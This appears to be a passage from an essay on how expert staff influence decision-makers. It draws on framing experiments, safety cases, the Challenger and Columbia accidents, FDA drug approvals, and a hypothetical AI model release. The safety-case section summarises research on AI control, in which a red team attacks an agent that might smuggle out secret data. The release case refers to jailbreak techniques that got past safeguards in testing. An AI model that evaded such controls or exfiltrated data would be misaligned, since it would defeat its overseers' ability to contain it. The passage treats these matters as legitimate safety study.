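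A survey can't show what happens when the decision is real. The politicians couldn't consult colleagues or ask questions, and their choice didn't affect any actual meals. They might have read more carefully if it had. But they also had no deadline or other business, and those pressures could make real decision-makers more careless than survey respondents.

Debate seems to weaken the effect. Druckman (2004), in *Political Preference Formation*, found that equivalence framing effects often disappeared when people also read the opposite wording or discussed the problem with people who had read it. A safety team that reports a 3 per cent failure rate will therefore have less influence if a product team in the same meeting reports a 97 per cent success rate.

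The way information is presented can also influence staff. *The effect of psychological bias on public officials' attitudes towards the implementation of policy instruments* reports that negatively worded risk information made officials more reluctant to use indirect policy instruments than direct ones. In a large British public organisation, junior staff, but not senior officials, were more likely to give advice that contradicted the evidence in front of them after learning what politicians preferred. Staff who appear to be framing evidence for a superior may therefore be following the superior's own preference.

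### Evidence that contradicts what she believes

A decision-maker who already has a strong view may resist even clear evidence. In *The Role of Evidence in Politics*, Baekgaard, Christensen and colleagues (2017) invited all 2,445 of Denmark's city councillors to take a survey, and 954 did. Danish councillors often disagree about whether public or private organisations should provide local services. The researchers first asked for their views on this, then showed them invented figures about two providers and asked which had performed better.

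In one version, 107 parents were satisfied with one school and 32 were dissatisfied, while 47 were satisfied with another school and 9 were not. The second school had fewer satisfied parents but a higher satisfaction rate, 84 per cent compared with 77. When the schools were called only A and B, about three-quarters of the councillors got the answer right, whatever their politics.

When the table called one school public and the other private, the councillors' views affected their arithmetic. In this experiment and a similar one on road maintenance, between 84 and 98 per cent of councillors answered correctly when the result fitted their views, compared with 38 to 61 per cent of those whose views it contradicted most strongly.

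In a third experiment by Baekgaard and colleagues, on rehabilitation after injuries, councillors saw one, three or five lines of figures, all pointing to the same provider. When the private provider did better, the councillors who most liked that result read the figures correctly more often than those who least liked it. This gap grew from 28 percentage points with one line to 50 with five, although the researchers had expected more evidence to help. Most of the increase came from better reading by councillors who liked the result, while those who disliked it hardly changed. The pattern was similar when the public provider did better, but the increase wasn't statistically significant.

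The question asked which provider did better according to the table, and outside experience doesn't change the answer. The councillors may still not have been deceiving themselves, since someone with long experience of private schools might reasonably trust that experience more than a single satisfaction survey. But this doesn't easily explain why more figures helped only one side. Baekgaard and colleagues suggest information overload and discomfort at unwelcome facts as possible reasons, though their experiment couldn't separate the two.

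A related experiment tested whether people read evidence more fairly when they have to defend their conclusions. Researchers told some councillors and members of the public that they would have to write an argument suitable for someone who disagreed with them. The table gives the estimated share who read figures on elder care correctly.

| Group | Evidence most against their views | Evidence most in line with their views | Gap |
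|---|---|---|---|
| Councillors, no justification | 57% | 92% | 35 points |
| Councillors, justification required | 44% | 98% | 54 points |
| Public, no justification | 32% | 83% | 51 points |
| Public, justification required | 47% | 81% | 34 points |

Having to justify themselves seems to have made the public less biased, although that result was close to what chance could produce. Councillors became more biased when they had to justify themselves, an effect that came from those who had held office for at least five years. Newly elected councillors showed no change. When the figures contradicted their views, the experienced councillors more often wrote about other matters, such as fairness or staff training. They may have learned in office to defend a position rather than reconsider it, but this is a guess, because the researchers looked into it only after seeing the main result.

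A chief executive isn't elected on a platform, so she may be freer than a councillor to change her mind. But if she has publicly promised a launch date, she is in a similar position, and requiring her to explain her decision in writing could make her look for reasons to keep the promise. It would probably work better to have her write down, before the tests, what result would change her mind.

These experiments suggest that staff can strengthen a view much more easily than they can overturn one. If the chief executive wants to launch, a product team that shows her the 97 per cent figure will meet little resistance, while the safety team's log may not convince her, however long it is. If she misreads the log, the safety team has not steered her, but the product team could exploit her bias by giving her only the figures she wants to see.

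Even people with no strong view give advice less weight than it deserves. In the usual experiment, someone makes an estimate, sees an adviser's estimate and can then revise her own. The weight of advice is how far she moves towards the adviser's estimate, from 0 if she ignores it to 1 if she adopts it. Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Weight of Advice in Decision-Making*, found an average weight of about 0.39. When both people are equally well informed, 0.5 would usually be better. Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, attribute this discounting to the fact that people know the reasons for their own opinions but not for other people's.

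Suppose the chief executive thinks a new technique will get past the safeguards 2 per cent of the time, and the safety team tells her 10 per cent. If she gives the team's estimate a weight of 0.39, she ends up at about 5 per cent. The team would have to claim almost 23 per cent to bring her to 10, so discounting gives honest staff a reason to exaggerate.

People vary a lot around this average. *Strategies for Revising Judgment* (Soll and Larrick, 2009) found that people often keep their own estimate unchanged, so the team may not change the chief executive's estimate at all. *The Detrimental Effects of Power on Confidence, Advice Taking, and Accuracy* (See, Morrison and colleagues, 2011) found that people with more power took less advice, partly because they were more confident. But a chief executive can't keep her own estimate if she never formed one. In Fehr and colleagues' card game, uninformed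 principals followed 94 per cent of recommendations. Technical staff should therefore have the most influence on questions that their superiors have never thought about.

### The dispute over nudges

A nudge is a change in how choices are presented that alters behaviour without banning any option or greatly changing its cost. Examples include making pension saving the default or telling households how much electricity their neighbours use. There is much more research on nudges than on politicians, so the nudge research might show how much presentation matters in general.

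Mertens, Herberz and colleagues (2022) combined more than 200 studies in *The Effectiveness of Nudging* and found that nudges had an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations. Changing the structure of a choice, such as its default, worked better than changing the information people received. The researchers also found signs of publication bias, the tendency for studies that find an effect to be published more often than studies that don't, and acknowledged that the true average could be much lower.

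Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) reanalysed the same data in *No Evidence for Nudging After Adjusting for Publication Bias*. They estimated how many unsuccessful studies were missing and what the average effect would be if those studies were included. The adjusted average was 0.04, which is hard to distinguish from zero. The evidence was against an average effect for changes in information and inconclusive for changes in structure.

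The correction depends on assumptions about studies nobody has seen. Some nudges may still work even if the average effect is near zero, because the studies differed widely and covered subjects from food to finance. DellaVigna and Linos (2022), in *RCTs to Scale*, avoided much of the problem of unseen studies because two American organisations that run nudges for governments gave them their full records. Those trials raised take-up of the desired behaviour by an average of 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 in trials published in academic journals. Publication bias explained much, but not all, of the difference.

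Published studies may overstate how much staff can influence decisions through wording. Few studies have tested framing on politicians, and journals may have preferred those that found an effect. The disease problem produced large effects, but it was designed to do so, and the Italian result is probably closer to what an ordinary report can achieve. Defaults have real consequences in an organisation, as the Oregon school budgets showed, so a default the chief executive can't change is a greater risk to her than the wording of a report.

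### The safety case as a format

Staff can also influence a decision through the kind of document they write. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. After an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, a public inquiry recommended that operators of North Sea platforms prepare a safety case for each installation. Nuclear plants and military aircraft have them too.

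A safety case starts with a claim, such as "releasing this model will not make serious network intrusions more likely". The argument breaks the claim into smaller ones that would together establish it. The company might claim that the model's safeguards block nearly all harmful requests, that monitoring will catch the rest, and that it can withdraw the model quickly if both fail. The company then gives evidence for each smaller claim, such as the results of the 400 attempts.

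This layout can limit uncertainty absorption, because a reader can trace a conclusion back to the evidence for it. In the release case, the claim that safeguards block nearly all harmful requests is based on the 97 per cent figure. A reader can follow that figure to the log and find the technique that worked 30 per cent of the time, which a slide with only the 97 per cent figure would not show.

In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), the engineer Nancy Leveson argues that the safety case format encourages confirmation bias, because people who have to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is and tend to overlook or explain away evidence that it isn't. She would rather have engineers try to show how the system could cause an accident. She also points out that there is little evidence that safety cases prevent accidents.

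Her main example is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. In September 2006, one caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably leaked onto a hot pipe. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had recently helped to prepare a safety case for the fleet. It had considered the part of the aircraft where the fire started and rated the risk there as tolerable.

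Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official *Nimrod Review* (2009), called the Nimrod aircraft's safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". Because the aircraft had flown for more than 30 years, the people involved assumed it was safe and treated the document as paperwork. BAE Systems presented the work as complete although it had left about 40 per cent of the hazards open and another 30 per cent unclassified. The officials responsible for the aircraft accepted the document, believing that someone had answered the open questions.

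Haddon-Cave found that QinetiQ, the independent adviser that was supposed to check the work, had approved the safety case without reading the reports behind it. He wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter and easier to understand, and he proposed calling them "risk cases" so that the people writing them would think about what could go wrong.

Defenders of the method reply that the document can include the search for objections. In *Assurance 2.0* (2020), Bloomfield and Rushby propose that authors look for "defeaters", reasons why a claim might be false or the evidence might not support it. Authors must record each defeater and either answer it or openly accept the remaining doubt. In the release case, the chief executive would see the gap that the slide concealed, because one defeater would read "Testers tried the step-by-step technique only 30 times."

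But the people who write the case still choose which defeaters to list, and a weak list could make a bad case look thorough. The reply to Leveson is convincing only if someone else also searches for objections, has the time and skill to find them, and gains nothing from approving the document. QinetiQ was only nominally independent. A chief executive can check whether reviewers are independent in practice by asking what they changed or rejected.

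Asking for a "risk case" instead of a safety case can create the opposite bias, with staff looking for confirmation that a launch is unsafe. A safety team may list every conceivable danger and leave the decision-maker unable to tell which ones matter. Staff still need to look for evidence against their own conclusion, whichever document they write.

AI researchers began to adapt the method in earnest in 2024. In *Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues distinguished four kinds of argument. A company might argue that its model can't cause a catastrophe, that outside controls would stop it, that it would behave well even though it could do harm, or that trustworthy AI advisers vouch for it. The first is the simplest, but developers can't use it once models become capable enough. The model in the release case gave usable help 12 times,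 so its developers can't argue that it's incapable and have to rely on safeguards.

The controls argument can include an organised search for ways the controls could fail. In *A Sketch of an AI Control Safety Case* (2025), Korbak, Clymer and colleagues imagine a company using an AI agent that might try to smuggle out secret data. A "red team" designs the best attack it can on the agent's behalf, and the company measures how often its controls stop the attack. The case depends on claims that the red team was good enough and that the controls will work as well in real use as in the test. These claims are hard to prove, but they give a sceptical reader something specific to challenge.

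METR's 2026 review of Anthropic's February risk report found a missing step in the argument, which didn't account for the possibility that AI might greatly speed up research before it could fully automate it. A reader who checked only whether each piece of evidence was accurate would have missed this gap. There is still no agreed standard for how strong an AI safety case must be, and supporters of the method can't yet point to accidents it has prevented. For now, it mainly helps a decision-maker by giving her and her reviewers something specific to question.

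### Honest brokers and open advocates

People disagree about whether staff should present evidence so as to get a particular decision. In *The Honest Broker* (2007), the political scientist Roger Pielke distinguishes several roles an expert can take. An issue advocate argues for one course of action, which narrows the choice. An honest broker sets out the options and what each would do, so that the decision-maker can choose according to her own values. In the release case, an advocate would recommend a three-month delay, while an honest broker would also list the two-day delay and the release without code.

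Pielke accepts open advocacy but objects to what he calls stealth issue advocacy, in which experts claim to be presenting only the science while steering people towards the policy they prefer. A memo that presents release and a three-month delay as the only options is stealth advocacy, whether or not the steering is intended. Pielke thinks the broker's role suits a committee with varied views better than one person, because individuals find it hard to think of options they dislike.

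One objection is that nobody can present evidence neutrally. The safety team has to put either 97 or 3 first, and it can't describe every possible release. In *Science, Policy, and the Value-Free Ideal* (2009), the philosopher Heather Douglas argues that experts also rely on values when they decide how much evidence is enough, because they must weigh the harm of a false alarm against that of a missed danger. This is a good reason for staff to state their judgements openly, but it doesn't justify choosing the wording most likely to get the decision they want. Even without perfect neutrality, they can print both figures and name the options they left out.

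Others think experts have to frame their message if they want anyone to listen. Nisbet and Mooney argued in *Framing Science* (2007) that scientists should present their findings in ways that connect with what their audiences already care about, while staying accurate. The climate scientist Stephen Schneider told *Discover* magazine in 1989 that scientists had to tell the whole truth, with all its doubts, but also needed simple and dramatic statements to get attention. He hoped they could be both honest and effective.

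The best argument for this view is that people discount advice. If the chief executive moves only 39 per cent of the way towards the team's estimate, an honest report of 10 per cent leaves her own estimate too low, while a false report of 23 per cent brings it to the correct 10 per cent. If she then makes the choice she would have made with full information, the team has lied to her but hasn't steered her by the definition used here.

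The team can't know in advance how much she will discount its figure. If she has no view of her own and believes the 23 per cent, she may halt a release that she would have approved on the true figure. If she discovers the exaggeration, she will allow for it next time and, as in Crawford and Sobel's model, will be able to trust only vague messages. The team will also no longer be able to convince her that something is urgent.

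Open advocacy seems to damage credibility less than one might fear. In *Does Engagement in Advocacy Hurt the Credibility of Scientists?*, Kotcher, Myers and colleagues (2017) showed 1,235 Americans a statement by a fictional climate scientist. In different versions he reported a finding, described the risks or called for a particular policy. His credibility suffered noticeably only when he recommended building more nuclear power plants. Participants saw a single statement by a stranger, so the study can't show how a chief executive would respond to the same team repeatedly recommending delay.

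Hidden slanting is riskier. In 1999, the World Meteorological Organization printed a graph of past temperatures on a report's cover. For recent decades, the graph used thermometer readings in place of tree-ring data, which no longer matched measured temperatures, but it did not make this substitution clear. When stolen emails about the graph became public in 2009, critics treated them as proof of fraud. An independent review led by Muir Russell (2010) found no reason to doubt the scientists' honesty, but called the graph misleading. Leiserowitz, Maibach and colleagues (2013) found in *Climategate, Public Opinion, and the Loss of Trust* that the affair reduced Americans' trust in climate scientists, mainly among conservatives and people with strongly individualistic views.

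A chief executive who works with the same team for years has more chances than the public does to notice when wording or format is steering her. In Yaniv and Kleinberger's experiments, people quickly formed opinions of their advisers, and advisers lost a good reputation more easily than they gained one. A team that openly recommends delay and prints both figures may be overruled this time, but she will have less reason to discount what it tells her about the next model.

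## When decision-makers overrule their experts or never hear them

Staff who report their evidence honestly can still fail to influence a decision, because the person with formal authority may reject their advice or a manager in between may not pass it on. Official inquiries into two space shuttle accidents and the files of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) record both problems in unusual detail.

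### The night before Challenger's launch

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Rubber O-rings had failed to seal a joint in one of its booster rockets, and hot gas escaped. Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, certified before each flight that they were ready. Its certificate then went up through three levels of NASA: project managers at the Marshall Space Flight Center, the shuttle programme's manager, Arnold Aldrich, and the head of space flight, Jesse Moore.

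The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident used testimony to reconstruct the decision to launch. The afternoon before, forecasters expected a temperature of about 26°F (−3°C) at launch. Thiokol's engineers in Utah feared that cold, stiff O-rings would seal too slowly. At a teleconference that evening, they told Marshall's managers that the coldest earlier launch, with O-rings at 53°F (12°C), had also let the most soot past the first seal. Bob Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, recommended against launching with O-rings any colder than that.

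Marshall's managers challenged the evidence. Someone pointed out that soot had also got past the seal on a flight at 75°F. Roger Boisjoly, one of Thiokol's seal experts, replied that much more had got past at 53°F, but he couldn't quantify his concern when asked. Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project for NASA, objected that Thiokol was inventing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 flights without it. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice.

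Hardy's last remark gave Thiokol something close to a veto, so anyone who wanted the launch needed Thiokol to reverse its position. Its managers asked for five minutes to talk in private and took about 30. Boisjoly and another engineer, Arnold Thompson, went over the evidence again and gave up when nobody seemed to be listening. Jerry Mason, the senior manager in the room, said it was time for a management decision and told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Mason, Lund and two other managers then made the decision. According to Boisjoly, no engineer in the room spoke in favour of launching.

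Thiokol came back on the line, said the data were inconclusive and recommended the launch. Mulloy's superior, Stanley Reinartz, asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. The Presidential Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed their position at Marshall's urging to accommodate a major customer, but Mason testified that NASA's comments had made little difference to him.

Late that night, Mulloy and Reinartz telephoned Aldrich to warn him that rough seas might prevent ships from recovering parts of the boosters. They didn't mention the argument about the O-rings, which Mulloy considered resolved and a matter for his own level. Marshall's director heard a reassuring summary at five in the morning, but he wasn't in the chain of command for the launch and told nobody above him. Aldrich, Moore and the launch director, Gene Thomas, didn't know that Thiokol had first advised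 against launching. Thomas testified that he would have waited for 53°F if he had known. People tend to say such things after an accident, but the commission also thought it highly unlikely that officials who knew all the facts would have launched.

If so, Mulloy and Reinartz steered the decision, even if they sincerely thought the problem was solved. They didn't have to persuade anyone, because the countdown was already running and the launch would go ahead unless somebody objected. Formally, a shuttle stayed on the ground until every level had certified it, but by the night before the launch every level had done so. That afternoon, NASA had told the launch team to call if any problems arose.

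### Who has to prove what

Boisjoly said the engineers had to prove beyond doubt that the launch was unsafe, when reviews normally required them to prove it was safe. Lund described the same reversal and said he noticed it only days later. "We couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work," he testified.

When evidence is weak, the burden of proof can decide the outcome by itself. In the release case, 30 attempts with the step-by-step technique put its true success rate between about 15 and 50 per cent. If the safety team can stop the release only by showing that the technique works more than half the time, it will fail, and the model will be released. If instead the product team can get a release only by showing that the technique works less than 5 per cent of the time, it will fail on the same evidence, and the model will be held back.

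Mulloy's questions were reasonable in themselves. Thiokol had chosen 53°F because that was the coldest temperature in its experience, not because it knew the seals would fail below it. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, argued for a delay that night, but he later said he could see why NASA objected to that figure. He couldn't understand how NASA could accept a launch below 40°F, which he believed was the lowest temperature at which anyone had claimed the motor was qualified.

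NASA's managers were less demanding about evidence for their own side. Mulloy cited two tests in which an O-ring had sealed at 30°F, but those tests used a test device, not a real joint. If he had asked Thiokol to prove that the joint would work at the forecast temperature, Thiokol could not have done that either.

A burden of proof can be just as unreasonable in the other direction. A safety team can block every release by demanding proof that a model will never cause harm, since no test could prove that. Deciding in advance what the threshold is and who has to meet it keeps either side from shifting the burden during an argument.

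### How damage came to seem normal

The sociologist Diane Vaughan, in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), looked for the cause of the disaster in the years before the teleconference. Engineers first found a damaged O-ring after a flight in 1981. They studied the damage, decided that the seal had enough margin and flew again. Later flights came back with similar or somewhat worse damage, which the engineers had by then learned to expect. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. According to the summary of her account in *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight*, pressure to produce, loyalty to the hierarchy and rule-following all contributed.

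Aldrich's testimony shows how the paperwork helped keep the O-ring problem from decision-makers. NASA required its projects to report every anomaly in flight, but the booster project filed no reports on O-ring erosion because it didn't classify it as an anomaly. One flight review gave figures for the damage. A review in early 1985 only referred back to that one, and later reviews noted only that the erosion had happened again and was of no concern. Uncertainty absorption took place over several flights, as each review relied on the conclusion of an earlier one.

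In July 1985, after a main seal failed on a flight, NASA placed a formal constraint on further launches. Mulloy then waived it for six flights in a row. Aldrich and Moore did not know about the constraint or the waivers.

Vaughan and the official inquiry differ over how much to blame the managers. The Presidential Commission found that NASA had played down the joint problem in briefings, and it criticised Marshall's habit of keeping serious problems to itself. Vaughan thought the managers had mostly followed the rules and believed what they reported. Boisjoly's testimony partly supports her, because he described test results that had made him comfortable with flying in normal conditions. If the engineers had also grown used to the damage, they would have given Moore much the same reassurance for most of those years, even with a direct line to him. Direct access would have helped most on the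 night before the launch, when the cold was outside the engineers' experience and they objected.

### The dispute over the engineers' charts

Edward Tufte, an expert on the display of data, argued in *Visual Explanations* that Thiokol's engineers had the evidence to stop the Challenger launch but presented it badly. They sent more than a dozen charts, and none plotted damage against temperature for every flight. So the discussion focused on two flights, one cold and one warm, in which soot had leaked past the seals. Tufte drew the missing graph, including the flights with no damage. It shows the worst damage at the cold end, and the forecast temperature for Challenger far below that of any earlier launch.

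Robison, Boisjoly and colleagues (1996), in *Representation and Misrepresentation*, reject this criticism. They say the engineers asked for the data they needed to explain the soot on the 53°F flight but never received them. They also object that Tufte's graph mixes O-ring temperatures from earlier flights with the forecast air temperature for Challenger, and that it combines two kinds of damage in one index, although the engineers were mainly worried about gas getting past the seal. Boisjoly was defending his own conduct, but these objections don't depend on his word.

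Tufte is right that flights without damage were relevant. A table of all the flights, however rough, would have answered the point about the 75°F flight by showing how much more often the seals had been damaged in the cold. But it couldn't have shown what would happen at 26°F, because nobody had flown at that temperature, so it would not have met the burden of proof that Lund thought he faced. Moore, Aldrich and Thomas would not have seen the table either. If Thomas's testimony is right, one sentence reporting Thiokol's original advice would have stopped the launch.

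### Columbia and the missing photographs

Seventeen years later, NASA lost the shuttle Columbia and another crew of seven. A piece of foam from the fuel tank had struck the left wing during launch in January 2003, and hot gas entered through the damage when the shuttle returned to Earth. NASA's design rules prohibited the tank from shedding foam, according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Decision Making at NASA* (2003), but foam had hit earlier shuttles without disaster, and managers had come to see it as a repair issue. The board compared this with the history of the O-rings. Vaughan largely wrote the chapter that makes this comparison, as *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* notes, so it is not independent support for her theory.

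The Challenger engineers had wanted more data for months, while the Columbia engineers wanted pictures of the wing, which NASA could probably have obtained within days. They had seen the foam strike on film and hoped that military satellites or telescopes could photograph the wing. In a passage reproduced by Spaceflight Now, the board counted three requests for pictures and at least eight missed opportunities to discover the damage.

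The requests for pictures went through informal contacts. When Linda Ham, who chaired the team managing the mission, heard about one of them, she asked colleagues who needed the pictures. She found nobody with an official requirement, and NASA withdrew the request. Her enquiries never reached the engineers assessing the damage. The burden of proof had again shifted to the engineers, who had to show that the damage was serious before they could get the pictures they needed to show it.

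Without photographs, the engineers estimated the damage with a computer model that Boeing had checked against much smaller pieces of debris. They concluded that the shuttle could land safely, but they were unsure where the foam had hit and whether the model applied. One of their slides had a reassuring heading about how cautious the model was, but near the bottom it gave the volume of the foam, 640 times that of the test piece. A manager then summarised the work for Ham's team and left out most of the doubts. Tufte later criticised the slide too. His complaint is stronger here than in the Challenger case because the engineers had the crucial number and put it where few people would notice it.

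A second group of advisers adds little if it accepts the same assumptions as the first. NASA also had separate safety staff who could have raised the alarm, but the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *The Accident's Organizational Causes* (2003) found that they often accepted critical risks without supporting analysis.

Furniss reports that the board's chairman, Hal Gehman, told Congress that nobody knows whether photographs would have saved the crew. The board later judged that NASA might have managed a rescue with a second shuttle if it had discovered the damage early. Ham couldn't choose between a rescue and a landing without knowing there was a hole in the wing, so her refusal of the photographs removed the option of a rescue, which nobody had presented to her.

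### How the FDA divides the work

Senior officials at the FDA usually hear from their experts, and the agency publishes much of what those experts write. A company needs the agency's approval to sell a drug, so it submits its trial results. Specialists in medicine, statistics, pharmacology and other fields review them and make recommendations. A division or office director normally decides, but the head of the centre responsible for that kind of product can overrule everyone below.

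The FDA can also ask a committee of outside experts to vote, though it doesn't have to follow the result. FDA staff frame the committee's choice by deciding whether to call a meeting, writing the questions and preparing the briefing papers.

Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023), in *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, compared 298 votes from 2010 to 2021 with the agency's actions. The FDA went against the committee's advice in 36 cases, or 12 per cent. An earlier study, covering 2008 to 2015, found a rate of 22 per cent. According to Fierce Biotech's *FDA goes against AdComm votes 22% of the time, study finds*, the agency was less likely to go against a united committee, and when the two disagreed, the FDA was usually stricter.

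When the FDA approves a drug that an advisory committee voted against, it doesn't always mean that officials overruled their advisers. By late 2022, the agency had approved 20 of 60 new drugs that had received negative votes, but half of those approvals came roughly two years or more after the vote, when the company may have had better evidence. The agency approved only 8 of 66 drugs within a year of a negative vote. It more clearly overruled its advisers on two cancer drugs, selinexor and olaparib. Committees voted to delay both until further trial results came in, and the FDA approved them without waiting.

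The agency's agreement with its committees does not show that the committees are in control, just as the safety team's approval rate did not show that the team was. Daval and colleagues point out that the agency may have organised the meeting to favour the result it wants. That possibility caused public controversy in the case of a drug for Alzheimer's disease.

### Aducanumab

In March 2019, the drug company Biogen stopped two large trials of aducanumab after an independent analysis suggested that they would fail. Biogen then reanalyzed the data and argued that one trial had succeeded. The fullest account of what followed is *The High Price of Aduhelm's Approval* (2022), a report from the House Oversight and Energy and Commerce Committees. The committees' Democratic leaders commissioned the report, which draws on the FDA's internal review.

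From mid-2019, FDA officials and Biogen analysed the data together, with at least 115 meetings, calls and substantial email exchanges in a year. Billy Dunn, who led the FDA's neuroscience office, thought the better trial might be a "home run". That September, an FDA statistician concluded that the drug had not met the standard for effectiveness. After the statisticians raised concerns, the working group stopped inviting them to its meetings.

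An advisory committee considered the drug in November 2020. Normally, the company and the FDA write separate briefing papers, but Dunn's office and Biogen wrote a joint one. Biogen could see the FDA's responses in draft, and FDA staff had Biogen take a paragraph the staff had written and move it to the company's own section. The statisticians got the draft two or three days before their comments were due. The internal review found that the paper gave the statisticians' doubts less weight than the case for approval, and that a joint paper was the wrong choice when the FDA's experts disagreed.

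The favourable presentation did not persuade the committee, and none of its 11 members recommended approval. Framing has less effect on people who can judge the evidence for themselves, and the members were specialists who had the trial data and knew that the second trial had failed.

In April 2021, an internal FDA council also reacted badly to the case for ordinary approval. Three weeks later, the agency told Biogen it would consider accelerated approval instead, which requires only an effect reasonably likely to predict a benefit to patients. Aducanumab cleared a protein called amyloid from the brain, and the FDA accepted that as sufficient when it approved the drug in June. The agency never asked the advisory committee whether clearing amyloid was enough, and three of the committee's members resigned in protest.

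Changing the approval route lowered the burden of proof, because Biogen could now sell the drug before showing that it slowed patients' decline. The company had until 2029 to finish a trial that would test this. In its defence, the FDA said that patients had few alternatives, and its internal review found that working closely with Biogen was consistent with its policy. The evidence does not clearly show which side was right. By the end of 2022, a similar drug, lecanemab, had slowed decline in a large trial, while another, gantenerumab, had failed.

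### Elevidys

Elevidys is Sarepta's gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a disease that gradually destroys boys' muscles. In 2023, FDA reviewers leaned towards rejecting it outright. Peter Marks, who headed the centre responsible for gene therapies, pushed for an advisory committee meeting first, according to reporting by Stat that BioPharma Dive cites. The meeting gave him a source of advice other than the reviewers. The committee narrowly supported the drug, and Marks overruled the reviewers to grant accelerated approval for children aged 4 and 5.

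A year later, Sarepta asked for a much wider approval. Three review teams and two senior officials recommended rejection. In a memo quoted by MedCity News, the reviewers said they saw no substantial evidence that the drug worked in patients of any age who could still walk. Marks looked at the same data and approved the drug for patients aged 4 and over, including those who could no longer walk. According to the FDA memo explaining his decision, the new data had verified a clinical benefit.

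Marks, a physician, wrote in his *Center Director Decisional Memo* on the first approval that he had read the staff's reviews and recommendations. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, he was an informed principal choosing the project he preferred. His staff had spent more time with the data than he had, but that did not let them steer him once he had formed his own view of what the data meant. The default didn't help them either, because it kept the drug off the market only until Marks, who could change it, was convinced.

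He may still have been wrong. In November 2025, the FDA limited Elevidys to patients who can walk, after two who could not had died of liver failure. But those deaths concern the drug's safety, so they don't settle the 2024 dispute, in which the reviewers' main objection was that the drug had not been shown to work.

The FDA has since become more willing to go against its outside advisers, or to do without them. In 2025, it departed from the committee's vote in three of seven cases, compared with 16 per cent from 2020 to 2024, according to figures from the investment bank Jefferies in BioSpace's *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025*. With only seven votes, three or more departures would occur by chance about 9 per cent of the time even if the old rate still applied.

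The fall in the number of meetings matters more. Daval and colleagues cite a study finding that committees reviewed more than half of new drugs in 2010 but only 6 per cent in 2021. Jefferies says that in September 2025 the agency decided to phase out meetings on individual drugs. If the agency never asked for a vote, it would have none to go against, so its rate of departure could fall to zero while outside experts lost all their influence.

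### Direct channels to the top

A direct channel lets staff take a warning past their managers to the person with formal authority. The channel can help only if that person doesn't already know about the problem.

| Decision | What the person in charge knew of the objections | What a direct channel might have changed |
|---|---|---|
| Challenger's launch | Nothing | The launch itself |
| Photographs of Columbia | That someone had asked, but not who or why | The refusal |
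| Aducanumab | The committee's vote and the statisticians' doubts | Little |
| Elevidys | The reviewers' written recommendations | Little |

Inviting people to speak up did little at NASA. Managers asked the Challenger launch team to report any constraints, then to call if a problem arose, and Reinartz asked on the teleconference whether anyone disagreed. Boisjoly stayed silent then because he thought he had done all he could and accepted that managers had the right to decide. He also said nobody had polled him. During Columbia's flight, Rodney Rocha, one of the engineers leading the damage assessment, drafted an email calling the refusal of photographs wrong and bordering on irresponsible. He didn't send it to the managers because he didn't want to jump the chain of command.

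A decision-maker therefore does better to question particular people than to wait for people to speak up. With one telephone call, Moore could have asked Thiokol's seal experts whether they would launch. But he would have needed a reason to think of the seals, and the flight reviews had given him none. A standing rule that the people who did the tests must speak for themselves would avoid that problem.

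After the Columbia accident, NASA gave its engineering and safety chiefs more independence from the shuttle programme and a formal way to dissent. In 2006, both recommended against launching the shuttle Discovery because parts of its tank might still shed dangerous foam. The agency's head, Michael Griffin, heard their objections and approved the launch. They put their dissent on record but did not appeal, partly because the crew could have taken refuge on the space station if foam had damaged the shuttle. Discovery returned safely, but that doesn't prove Griffin right, since shuttles with damaged O-rings had returned safely too. Unlike Moore, though, Griffin knew about the objections when he decided.

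### Putting dissent on record

For *Disagreements Within the US Food and Drug Administration* (2020), MacGregor, Zhang and colleagues searched the published files on 174 new drugs that the agency approved from 2011 to 2015. About a quarter of the files recorded at least one disagreement, and 12 showed a dispute over whether to approve the drug at all. In these 12 disputes, medical reviewers, statisticians and review team leaders often opposed approval. Division directors opposed it in only one of the nine disputes that involved them, and office directors in none of their five.

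We can't tell from the files whether senior officials regularly overrule cautious experts, because the FDA publishes such files only for drugs it approves. Cases in which a reviewer's dissent stopped a drug are therefore missing. In 11 of the 12 disputed approvals, the agency required further studies or special safety measures. These may have been concessions to the dissenters, but the agency imposes similar conditions on many drugs that nobody disputed. MacGregor and colleagues did not examine whether drugs with recorded dissent later caused more harm, which would be a better test of whether officials should have listened.

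A public record can also help people outside the agency who have authority of their own. The committee's vote on aducanumab and the statisticians' doubts were public, and several hospitals and insurers declined to use or pay for the drug. Biogen, which had forecast peak sales of up to $18 billion a year, earned only $3 million from it in 2021. In April 2022, Medicare, the government insurance programme for older Americans, restricted coverage to patients in approved studies. The published dissent was only one reason buyers held back, along with the drug's side effects and its price, which was at first $56,000 a year.

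A reviewer who records an objection to every approval protects himself from blame, but his superior can't learn from those objections which drugs are dangerous. A private record of dissent may only help investigators after an accident. The record is more useful if the decision-maker must answer it in writing before she acts, as Marks did, because she then can't claim ignorance and others can compare her reasons with the objection. But the experiment with Danish councillors suggests that having to justify a conclusion doesn't always make people read evidence more fairly, so a written answer may be better at informing outsiders than at changing her mind.

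## Who advises and who decides on AI releases

Because of the FDA's procedures, Peter Marks saw the reviewers' objections to Elevidys. At NASA, the engineers' objection to launching Challenger stopped two levels below Jesse Moore. AI companies write most of their own rules on who is told what before a release. OpenAI has published several versions of its rules, which show how a change in wording can shift influence among staff, executives and directors.

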